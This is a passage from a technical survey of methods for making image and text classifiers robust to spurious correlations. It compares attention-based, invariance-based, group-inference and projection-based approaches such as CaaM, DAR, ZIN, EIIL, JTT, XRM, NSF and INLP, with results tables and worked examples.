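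Removing λ would bring the formula closer to the theory, but the added term would then be the average context vector of the training set, which is the same for every image and can do no more than a constant in the classifier. Yet when Yang and colleagues removed λ, EMOT-Net kept 2.1 points of its 3.0-point gain on EMOTIC, and EmotiCon kept 3.3 of 3.9. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra linear layer that CCIM adds, which they did not test by itself. Removing P(z) instead lowered scores by 0.1 to 1.1 points across the two networks and three datasets.

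The content of the dictionary does seem to matter. With random vectors in place of the prototypes, EMOT-Net scored 26.6% on EMOTIC, worse than without the module. Prototypes from a network pretrained on objects rather than places gave 28.7%, and prototypes from unmasked images gave 29.9%. CCIM may therefore be useful for adding information about typical scenes, even if it does not estimate a causal effect.

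### Two complementary attention maps

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* introduces the Causal Attention Module (CaaM), which also starts from back-door adjustment but does not use a fixed dictionary. The paper raises two objections to dividing the data by labeled contexts. First, some combinations of object and context hardly exist, such as fish in the sky, so contexts have to be merged into larger groups. Second, these groups may also differ in core features. Birds in the sky have their wings spread, for example, so a method that discards whatever differs between "sky" and "ground" may discard wings.

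CaaM therefore learns its own division of the data, together with two attention maps. If z is the attention score for a part of the feature map x, the module computes

c = sigmoid(z) · x and s = sigmoid(−z) · x

A part's weights in c and s sum to 1, so a part with a weight of 0.8 in c, which should contain the core features, has a weight of 0.2 in s, which should contain the spurious ones. In vision transformers, the module applies one softmax to the scores and another to their negatives, which separates the features less cleanly. For example, if three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the patch with a score of 1 gets a weight of 24% in both maps.

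Nothing in these formulas determines which map will contain the bird. That depends on training, which alternates between two objectives. Let R be the cross-entropy loss on all the data, Rₜ the loss on part t of the current partition, and Pₜ an invariance penalty on that part. The first objective trains the attention and three classifiers, f, g and h:

minimize R(f(c + s)) + R(h(s)) + Σₜ [Rₜ(g(c)) + λPₜ(c)]

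The classifier f uses all the features, which prevents the two maps from jointly losing information. The classifier g uses only the supposed core features and makes the predictions at test time. The classifier h uses only the supposed spurious features, and the researchers train it with the attention held fixed.

The second objective changes the partition to make h as unstable as possible:

maximize Σₜ [Rₜ(h(s)) + λPₜ(s)] over the assignment of images to parts

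On Waterbirds, an ideal partition would put the birds on their usual backgrounds in one part and the exceptions in another. The background would then predict the label perfectly in the first part and always be wrong in the second, so no classifier that relied on it could be optimal in both. Training c on this partition should therefore remove the background from c. Separating c and s more clearly should then lead to a better partition, and the cycle is repeated between 5 and 20 times. The first partition comes from an ordinary ERM network, on the assumption that it has learned the bias.

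### An invariance method with its own environments

The penalty Pₜ in the main text of the paper is exactly the gradient penalty of IRMv1, with the parts of the partition as environments. The appendix explains that the code uses this penalty only to choose the partition. To train the attention, the researchers use a different invariance penalty. They fit a separate linear classifier Wₜ on c in each part and penalize the variation between these classifiers:

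(1/m) Σₜ (‖Wₜ − W̄‖₂ / ‖Wₜ‖₁)²

where m is the number of parts and W̄ is the average classifier, which takes the place of g at test time. This is another way to pursue IRM's original goal.

CaaM therefore combines the two approaches, using attention to separate the features and an invariance penalty to decide which of them to keep. According to the appendix, the penalty is important because without it, minimizing the sum of the losses on all parts would be much the same as ordinary training (ERM).

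Like CCIM, CaaM only loosely follows back-door adjustment. It gives every part the same weight, 1/m, regardless of size, and it splits the data into whichever parts make h unstable, which need not match the values of a real confounder. The paper's convergence argument also assumes that the representation consists of separate causal and confounding features. The argument shows that the correct solution is stable once training reaches it, but doesn't establish that training will do so.

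### CaaM's results on NICO

The NICO test was designed to be hard. For each of the ten animals, the researchers kept all the selected training images from the most common of seven contexts but only 2% of those from the rarest. They balanced these contexts in the test data and added three new ones. The table gives test accuracy for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (T2T-ViT-7).

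| Method | ResNet-18 | T2T-ViT-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without CaaM | 42.6% (42.5% with standard attention) | 35.6% |
| ReBias | 45.2% | 35.7% |
| CaaM with labeled contexts | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| CaaM with its own partition | 46.6% | 37.6% |

ReBias, an earlier method, makes the representation statistically independent of a second network that can detect only local patterns. CaaM did better than ReBias with both architectures and did not need context labels. Its own partition was at least as good as one based on the labels, although differences of less than a point may be due to chance, since the table does not show how much results varied between runs.

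Learning the partition was important. With a random partition in each round, ResNet-18 reached only 43.4% accuracy, about one point more than with standard attention. Restarting the network from random weights in each round gave 44.5%. The number of parts mattered less. In a version with labeled contexts, accuracy was 44.9% with two parts and 45.8% with four, and eight parts gave about the same accuracy as four.

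On ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad image classes, the researchers checked where the attention fell. The share of the most strongly attended areas that lay inside the object's bounding box rose from 69.7% to 78.4% for ResNet-18 and from 55.4% to 58.8% for the transformer. The attention was still inaccurate when an image contained several objects, such as two bears or a horse with people. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 test images also rose, from 94.8% to 96.2% for ResNet-18 with attention, so CaaM improved on NICO without losing accuracy on familiar data.

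### Replacing average pooling

CaaM trains the whole network, whereas Chew and Wang's Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) keeps an ERM network's convolutional layers fixed and learns attention only at the end of the network. DAR extends Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which fits a new last layer on balanced data.

In many image networks, the last convolutional layer outputs a grid of locations for each feature, and average pooling reduces this grid to one number. Suppose a feature with a grid of four locations responds to both feathers and ripples. The average is 1 whether the response is 4 at the bird's location or 4 at a water location, with 0 everywhere else. A new last layer receives the same number in both cases, so it cannot keep the feathers while dropping the ripples. If attention gave the bird's location a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the weighted sums would be 3.88 for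 the feathers and 0.04 for the ripples.

DAR learns such weights in three steps:

1. Train the network by ERM as usual.
2. Replace average pooling with an attention module. Several learned query vectors are compared with the features at each location, and the locations that match a query best get the most weight.
3. Train only this module and the last layer on a balanced set, which has 1,000 images in these experiments.

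The module has two layers. The first adapts the queries to the image, and the second uses the adapted queries to collect the features. The module contains no information about position, so a location's weight depends on its content rather than its position.

### The core effect percentage

To find out how much a network relies on each feature, Chew and Wang replace one part of an image and measure how far the output moves. Let E_core be the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs when the core part is replaced by that of another image, and E_spu the same for the spurious part. The core effect percentage (CEP) is the average over images of

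E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%

If replacing the core part changes the outputs by a total of 6 and replacing the spurious part changes them by 2, the CEP is 75%. A value near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the core part. The measure also works for a single feature or location, but it requires images whose core and spurious parts can be replaced separately.

Chew and Wang used Dominoes, a ten-class version of the earlier images with a digit above a photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit matches it in 95% of the training images. The CEP values for the networks' predictions were:

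| Method | CEP |
|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| ERM trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

DAR came within half a point of a network that could not benefit from using the digit during training. When Chew and Wang trained the same attention module to predict the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%. The ERM network therefore still contained both kinds of information, and the module could select either.

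The values inside the ERM network support their explanation. Many features had a CEP near 50% when measured over the whole grid, but individual locations were mostly close to 0% or 100%, so the two kinds of information were separate until average pooling mixed them. Dominoes is an ideal case for this explanation because the digit and the photograph never overlap.

### DAR on six datasets

Among the other datasets, Spawrious consists of generated photographs of dogs whose breed correlates with the background, and Spuco-Animals extends the idea of Waterbirds to four classes. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. The networks are ResNet-18 models trained from random weights, and the results are averages over three runs.

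| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Chew and Wang's figures measure accuracy over all examples that contradict the spurious correlation, including easier groups as well as the worst one. This explains why ERM scores 90.8% on CelebA here, while its worst-group accuracy in other studies is often below 50%. The datasets also differ in size from the usual versions.

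DAR beat DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The gains were smallest on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where hair and facial features partly overlap. Group DRO did better than DAR on Waterbirds, and subsampling the groups did slightly better on Spawrious, at 98.8%. Chew and Wang report that DAR still beat DFR with a larger network, with pretrained weights and with a weaker correlation.

More trainable weights do not explain DAR's gain, since retraining the last convolutional layer on Spuco-Animals involves more weights than DAR but helped less. DFR and DAR both improved when Chew and Wang gave them better features by training the original network with spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that counteracts gradient starvation. DAR still outperformed DFR. On Colored MNIST, where color and shape occupy the same pixels, DAR did no better than DFR.

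### Cropping with pretrained attention

DAR needs balanced data to learn where the core feature is. Attending on Attention (A²) (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) instead uses the attention of DINOv2 vision transformers, which learned from unlabeled images. These models tend to attend to the main object in the foreground, so A² can crop the image around it and discard most of the background before classification.

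Training with labels seems to make this kind of attention worse. Rammohan and colleagues compared two transformers with the same architecture and training images. On Waterbirds, the one trained without labels placed 69% of its attention inside the bird's bounding box, compared with 39% for the one trained with labels.

Among models trained without labels, the smaller ones located objects better. The smallest DINOv2 model, with 21 million parameters, placed 82% of its attention on the bird, while the largest, with 1.1 billion, placed 61%. The largest model does best in an intermediate layer. In its later layers, more of the attention goes to register tokens, which are extra slots that do not correspond to any part of the image. The large model still produces more informative features, so A² uses both:

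1. Run the small model and average the attention weights over its attention heads.
2. Take the 64 × 64 pixel square with the most attention, then the best 32 × 32 square that does not overlap it. Together they cover about 10% of a 224 × 224 image.
3. Enlarge both crops and pass them through the large model.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the combined features, without group labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for MetaShift Animals, where it gives worst-class accuracy. That dataset has eight kinds of animal, and each appears in different contexts at test time. In the two Spawrious columns, backgrounds correlate one-to-one and many-to-many with the breeds. A full-image probe is a logistic regression on the features of the uncropped image.

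| Method | Model for features | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Waterbirds | Cat vs. Dog | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image probe | large | 77.7% | 52.4% | 92.8% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| A² | large | 79.9% | 64.6% | 95.3% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| DFR (uses group labels) | large | 89.9% | 73.9% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| DFR (uses group labels) | small | 74.9% | 49.9% | 90.4% | 54.5% | 72.0% |
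| DFR + A² | small | 88.8% | 64.6% | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |

A² beat the full-image probe on three of the five benchmarks, with the largest gain on many-to-many Spawrious. It scored about the same as the probe on Cat vs. Dog and five points lower on Animals. DFR with the same large model did better than A² on four of the five, but it needs group labels. The two methods can also be combined, and with the small model, adding the crops to DFR improved all five results by 0.6 to 14.7 points.

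The choice of region matters more than cropping itself. With a single crop per image, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.4% with the small model's attention, 89.9% with the large model's and 47.4% with random crops. Crops centered on the annotated bounding box gave 93.8%, so the small model's attention was about as useful as a human annotation. When Rammohan and colleagues chose the crop with GradCAM, which finds the regions that most influence a trained classifier, accuracy was only 62.9%. Like attention trained by ERM, GradCAM can select the spurious feature.

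They also compared A² with iFAM, which trains its attention on each dataset. The better of two iFAM versions reached 96.1% on Waterbirds, slightly more than A². Rammohan and colleagues argue that iFAM partly relies on the birds being near the center. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 100% on the most centered 1% of test images to 81.8% on the least centered 1%, while that of A² fell from 83.3% to 72.7%. But iFAM was still more accurate on the off-center birds, and each subset contains only about 58 images.

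A² roughly doubles the computation of a full-image probe because the large model has to process two crops. More fundamentally, it assumes that the core feature is the main object and that the spurious feature lies elsewhere. On CelebA, the task depends on the hair, which the pretrained attention does not single out, so Rammohan and colleagues had to train a small adapter to redirect the attention.

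## What each method has to be told about the confounder

The camps part first over what a user has to supply. If a classifier relies on the background of bird photographs, IRM needs to know which nature reserve each photograph came from. DFR needs a few hundred photographs with known backgrounds. Five further methods, called ZIN, EIIL, JTT, XRM and NSF, try to infer the missing labels. ("Confounder" has its loose sense here, the spurious feature itself.)

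| Information | Methods | Must someone know the spurious feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment label for every training example | IRM, V-REx, CORAL | no |
| Group or spurious-feature label for every training example | Group DRO, LEACE, KINDER | yes |
| Balanced sample with group labels | DFR, DAR | yes |
| Verbal description | PRIFT | yes |
| Marks on image patches | ProtoPDebug | only well enough to recognize it |
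| Metadata, such as time or place | ZIN | no, but someone must know how the metadata relate to the label |
| Only an assumption about training | EIIL, JTT, XRM, NSF, CaaM | no |

Some methods, such as Spread Spurious Attribute, fall between these rows. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), it uses a small labeled set to train a first model to predict groups, then runs Group DRO on the predicted groups.

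### Why pooled data cannot identify the spurious feature

The method that needs the least information would use only the inputs and their labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example that this cannot work in general. The table restates the example with 800 colored digits, where a feature "matches" if it points to the correct label. Each sum gives the counts in two environments of 400 digits each.

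| Features that match the label | Pooled data | If shape is the core feature | If color is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 510 | 240 + 270 | 272 + 238 |
| Shape only | 90 | 60 + 30 | 48 + 42 |
| Color only | 170 | 80 + 90 | 68 + 102 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 + 10 | 12 + 18 |

If shape is the core feature, it matches the label for 75% of digits in both environments, while color matches for 80% in one and 90% in the other. If color is the core feature, it matches for 85% in both, while shape matches for 80% in one and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in the two cases, so an algorithm trained only on them has to give the same answer in both. IRM can distinguish the cases if it is given environment labels.

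Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. They compared Colored MNIST, where shape is the core feature, with a variant called MCOLOR, where color is. In both tests, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Inputs and labels alone provably cannot identify the core features in general. Whatever the true core features are, a different set that includes some of the spurious features could have produced the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. A method without environment labels therefore needs either extra information or an assumption about which features are spurious.

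### ZIN: splitting the data by metadata

ZIN uses extra information Z about each example, such as when or where someone took the photograph. A small network ρ assigns examples to K environments from Z alone, while a second network learns a representation Φ that is invariant across them:

minimize over Φ and w, maximize over ρ and w₁, …, w_K: R(w∘Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ)]

Here R is the average loss and Rₖ is the part of it that comes from environment k. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier wₖ for environment k would improve on the shared classifier w. The partition maximizes this improvement, so a representation that contains an unstable feature incurs a large penalty.

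Let H(Y | X) be the lowest achievable loss when predicting the label Y from X. ZIN identifies the core features under two conditions:

1. **The core features stay stable.** For every partition ρ, H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features). Once the core features are known, the environment adds no information about the label.
2. **Every spurious feature is unstable somewhere.** For each spurious feature s, some partition makes H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, ρ(Z)) at least as large as a positive constant.

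The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that λ is suitable, that every feature contributes information of its own, and that adding a feature to a spurious one does not reduce the penalty to zero. Under similar assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Their main proof covers selecting features from a given list, and they give no guarantee for a deep network that constructs its own features.

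The first condition rules out metadata that directly cause the label or result from it. One experiment classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region. Accuracy there was 58.3% with ERM, 66.1% when ZIN used location and 62.5% when it used climate data, which violate the condition because climate itself helps to predict land cover.

More metadata helped in another experiment, which tested whether a network could recognize smiling on CelebA without relying on gender. ERM's worst accuracy across the test environments was 47.6%, and ZIN did no better with one annotation other than gender. ZIN reached 63.5% with four such annotations and 67.3% with seven, while IRM reached 75.0% with gender labels. A user can therefore get much of the benefit without naming gender as the confounder, but cannot check the first condition directly because it refers to the unknown core features.

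### EIIL: splitting the data by what a network has learned

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, replace the metadata with an assumption that ordinary training has learned the spurious feature. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference network by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to maximize the IRMv1 gradient penalty of the frozen network.
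3. Train a new network with IRM or Group DRO on the inferred environments.

The earlier Colored MNIST calculation illustrates step 2. A predictor that used only color had gradients of −0.087 and +0.087 in the original environments. Putting every digit whose color matches its label in one environment and the rest in the other changes the gradients to −0.26 and +1.47. Creager and colleagues prove that such a split violates the invariance constraint as strongly as possible if the reference network relies only on the spurious feature.

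In the example with 800 digits, shape matches the label for 75% of digits on both sides of this split (510 of 680 and 90 of 120), so IRM can keep shape but has to drop color. Splitting by shape instead would make color look equally stable, at 85% on both sides (510 of 600 and 170 of 200). EIIL therefore removes the feature that the reference network learned, whether or not it is spurious.

With the right reference network, the inferred environments can work better than the original ones. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with group labels reached 84.6%. A partly trained reference network worked better there than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn the background early.

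EIIL fails when ERM learns the core feature instead of the spurious one. Creager and colleagues varied how well shape predicts the label in Colored MNIST by changing the share of flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than color did, so ERM learned shape and EIIL penalized its use.

A partition that can place each example freely could also put all positive examples in one environment and all negative examples in the other, which would make every feature look unstable. Lin and colleagues show that this freedom violates their first condition. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, therefore penalize any dependence between environment and label. Their method, EDNIL, trains one classifier per environment and assigns each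 example to the classifier that predicts it best.

In the census data used to test EDNIL, race and sex predicted income during training, and the correlation was reversed at test time. EDNIL reached 77.5% accuracy with the penalty and 41.3% without it, compared with 40.7% for ERM and 70.2% for EIIL.

### JTT: repeating the errors

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a network's errors more directly. JTT trains a first network by ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training examples that this network misclassifies. It then repeats each of these examples several times in the training set and trains a second network by ERM.

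JTT assumes that early errors come mainly from minority groups. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up 19.1% of all errors. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Over four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO.

Part of this gain comes from balancing the classes. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so waterbirds on water were also overrepresented among the errors, even though their background matches their class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the repeated examples, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as with the original errors.

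Nguyen (2022) reports in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that a simpler method compares favorably with JTT. The method fits the features and the classifier on separate parts of the training data.

Mislabeled examples are a problem for JTT because the first network can misclassify them too. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the Waterbirds training images at random, and the first network predicts only from the background. It will misclassify about 228 correctly labeled birds on unusual backgrounds and about 228 mislabeled birds on usual ones. JTT repeats both, so half of the repeated examples have the wrong label.

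EIIL would also have trouble with these data. The bird would match the label for only half of the examples in the environment of exceptions but nearly all in the other, so the core feature would look unstable. Colored MNIST avoids this problem, even though 25% of its labels are flipped, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colors after flipping the labels. The flipped labels are therefore equally common on both sides of a split by color.

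### XRM: making a network more biased

JTT depends on stopping the first network at the right time. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, but dropped outside that range. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that choosing this point requires the group labels that such methods are supposed to replace. Their alternative, cross-risk minimization (XRM), works as follows:

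1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. At each training step, let each network predict the labels of the other half. Replace a label with this prediction with probability (p − 1/c) · c/(c − 1), where p is the network's confidence and c is the number of classes.
3. Repeat with different settings and keep the pair of networks that changed the most labels by the end.
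4. Put every example that either network misclassifies in one environment and the rest in the other.
5. Run Group DRO or another method, with each combination of label and environment as a group.

With two classes, step 2 replaces the label with probability 2p − 1, where p is the prediction's confidence. This probability is 80% at 90% confidence and zero at 50%. If one network misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the other may train on it as a landbird and rely even more on the background. Memorized labels can't mask the mistake, because each network classifies images from outside its own half.

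Group DRO reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments with groups inferred by XRM, and 80.5% with human group labels. ERM without human group labels reached 63.9%. The inferred groups did not work as well with every method. On CivilComments, group subsampling reached 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human ones.

XRM assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four versions of Colored MNIST:

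| Core feature | Training labels matched by shape | Training labels matched by color | ERM test accuracy | XRM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Color | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Color | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helped whenever shape was the core feature and hurt whenever color was, regardless of which feature predicted the training labels better. The versions with the same two percentages have identical pooled data, so a user could not have told from those data whether XRM would help or hurt.

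### NSF: reading the bias from the spread of samples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, infer the groups from where examples lie in the representation. Their method, NSF (short for "neutralizing spurious features"), has five steps:

1. Train a network by ERM and average the features of each class to get its centroid.
2. Within each class, treat examples that lie closer to another class's centroid as the minority group.
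3. Average the majority and minority groups separately. The midpoint of the two averages estimates where the centroid would be without the spurious correlation.
4. Learn a scale w and an offset b for each feature, so that w(x − b) + b moves the examples of each class toward its corrected centroid.
5. Train a new classifier on equal numbers of majority and minority examples.

The linear example from the discussion of gradient starvation shows why this can work. Positive examples have a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of 5 in 95% of cases and −5 in the rest. Their centroid is (1, 4.5), and the negative centroid is (−1, −4.5). A positive example at (1, −5) is 9.5 away from its own centroid but only about 2.1 from the negative one, so step 2 identifies it as an exception. The midpoint of (1, 5) and (1, −5) is (1, 0), so the spurious feature cancels out.

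Li and colleagues prove that in a model of this kind, the split is correct if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

where ρ is the share of majority examples and B is the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. If the two features are equally large, the left side is always below 1, so NSF finds no exceptions and corrects nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method.

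NSF reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%. The inferred groups were important, since random groups gave only 74.0% on Waterbirds when the researchers tested the transformation without a new classifier. However, the researchers learned the transformation from validation data, whose balanced backgrounds make the Waterbirds test easier.

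The NSF paper describes its assumption as independent of the task, unlike that of methods that treat simple features as spurious. However, label noise can make NSF remove a core feature. If the larger feature is the core one and 5% of labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples lie near the other class's centroid. NSF then treats them as a minority group and neutralizes the feature that separates the classes.

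Swapping the label and the spurious feature on CelebA did not cause this failure. Worst-group accuracy for predicting gender rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, but ERM already did well on this task, so it is an easy test.

### Group labels return through tuning

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues needed them on the validation data to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

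EIIL also depends on group labels in the validation set. In the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 77.8% with those labels and 41.7% without them. Without the labels, EIIL did worse than both ERM (54.3%) and XRM (89.1%).

Published comparisons can obscure this use of labels. Li and colleagues list JTT and AFR as using no group labels for validation, but the results they report for both methods were obtained using those labels. This makes NSF's advantage look smaller than it would be in an equal comparison.

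Tuning needs far fewer group labels than training with Group DRO. With 119 labeled validation images, JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but with half as many it reached only 76.0%. Anyone who can label these images already knows the spurious feature, though, and could use the labels for training. DFR does this with the full validation sets, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was six to seven points higher than JTT's.

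Some methods can be tuned without group labels. Huang and colleagues chose EDNIL's settings using held-out data from the training distribution, and XRM's settings are chosen by counting the labels it changes. Pezeshki and colleagues support using this count by showing that it correlates strongly with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A user without group labels has to assume that the correlation also holds on a new dataset.

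### What would show which information is cheapest

These studies use different encoders, tuning rules and amounts of data, so their results do not show how much human work each kind of information requires. An experiment to measure this would give every method the same encoder and training data, set a target such as 85% worst-group accuracy, and record the work needed to reach it. That work would include finding the spurious feature, writing prompts or marking patches, and labeling any examples used for tuning.

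The datasets should include pairs such as Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, as well as versions with mislabeled examples. Otherwise the experiment would favor methods whose assumptions fit the benchmark.

Group labels may take little time to collect when the spurious feature is known and easy to see. At five seconds per image, labeling 119 backgrounds takes about ten minutes, roughly as long as XRM needs to run on Waterbirds. Inferring the groups is more useful when nobody knows what to label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs without environment labels, XRM separated planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes from less typical images. A person could inspect such a split, decide whether the feature is spurious, and only then label a small balanced sample. The experiment should also test this combination, because the person's judgment adds information that the pooled data lack.

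## When the confounder cannot be separated from the signal

A method may fail to remove a spurious feature even when we know what the feature is. Projection assumes the feature has its own direction in the representation, and attention assumes it has its own place in the input. Invariance training assumes the feature's relation to the label varies between environments while the core feature's relation stays the same.

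A dataset can satisfy one of these assumptions and break another. In Colored MNIST, color and shape occupy the same pixels, so no attention map can separate them, but IRM can because only color's correlation with the label changes across training environments. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different pixels, so an attention map can separate them, but the training set is a single environment and IRM needs at least two.

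### A projection that keeps the spurious feature

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, (s, y), where s is the spurious feature and y is the core feature. Each is 1 or −1. The core feature y always equals the label, both labels are equally common, and s equals y in 90% of examples.

Among examples with s = 1, the average of y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The prototypes for the two values of s are therefore (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). Their difference points partly toward the label because the average example with s = 1 is also mostly positive. Projecting it out leaves a single coordinate:

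r = 0.78y − 0.62s

| Label y | Spurious feature s | Share of examples | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.16 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.16 |

The average of r is zero at both values of s, so r and s are uncorrelated and a linear classifier cannot predict s from r. But changing s while keeping y fixed changes r by 1.25, and among examples with the same label, r determines s exactly.

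The sign of r gives the correct label in all four rows, but the majority examples are now close to the boundary. Suppose each coordinate of the original representation also contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses only the core coordinate is then right 98% of the time. One that uses r is right for 62% of majority examples and 99.8% of minority examples, or 66% overall. The projection has reversed the reliance on s, much as a strong IRM penalty did with an actor's name in ActorCorr.

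Computing prototypes within each class avoids the problem. The prototypes are (1, 1) and (−1, 1) for positive examples, and (1, −1) and (−1, −1) for negative examples. The difference is (2, 0) in both classes, so projecting it out removes s exactly and leaves y. KINDER has a variant that works this way, with a prototype for each combination of group and label. PRIFT instead takes its direction from a prompt, so the direction depends on what the encoder associates with the prompt's words.

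He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the conflict is general. If any linear score has the same overall average at both values of s, changing s within a class must shift its average by −βd. Here d is the difference in average score between positive and negative examples with the same s, and β is the difference in the share of positive labels between the two values of s. In the example, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and d is 1.56, which gives the shift of −1.25.

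When the label is correlated with the confounder s, a linear score that predicts the label cannot have the same average for every value of s both overall and within each class. Similarly, with nonlinear erasure, a score that is completely independent of s overall but still informative about the label must depend on s within at least one class.

### Probes that learn the task

INLP uses a linear classifier, or probe, to find the spurious feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin probe can use core features even when the spurious feature alone would let it classify every example correctly. It does so if the core features also predict s for the examples nearest the boundary of the ideal probe.

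Suppose instead that the spurious coordinate is twice as large, 2 or −2, in the examples where it disagrees with the label. A probe with weights of 1 on s and 0 on y has a margin of 1 on the majority and 2 on the exceptions. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give a margin of 1 on both groups, with a squared norm of 0.56 instead of 1, so the maximum-margin probe also uses y.

Projecting out this probe's direction changes the second coordinate from y to 0.8y − 0.4s. A classifier that used only that coordinate now depends on the spurious feature. Projecting out the remaining direction as well would leave nothing.

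Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in real representations. They trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the spurious feature, so the feature could not help predict the label. INLP should therefore have left the classifiers' predictions unchanged. On MultiNLI, with labels reduced to contradiction or no contradiction, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation words and the label were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

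Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the spurious feature. With 80% agreement between the two, accuracy began to fall after seven projections. At that point, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

These experiments kept the final classifier frozen. Refitting it could compensate for some of the mixing but could not restore information the projections had deleted.

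Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the network so that a second classifier cannot predict the spurious feature. It reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but left a substantial amount, and it did not significantly reduce reliance on the spurious feature in the other three datasets. It even made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation.

The second classifier's accuracy is also hard to interpret. If the spurious feature matches the label in 80% of examples, the classifier can still predict the feature with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only the label. Lowering that accuracy to 50% would require removing useful signal, but an accuracy of 80% does not establish that the spurious feature is gone.

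### Exact removal can still lower accuracy

The methods discussed so far damage the core features in the attempt to remove the spurious one. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that accuracy can fall even when removal leaves the core features intact. They study linear regression with more features than training examples, where many combinations of weights fit the data and training finds the one with the smallest norm.

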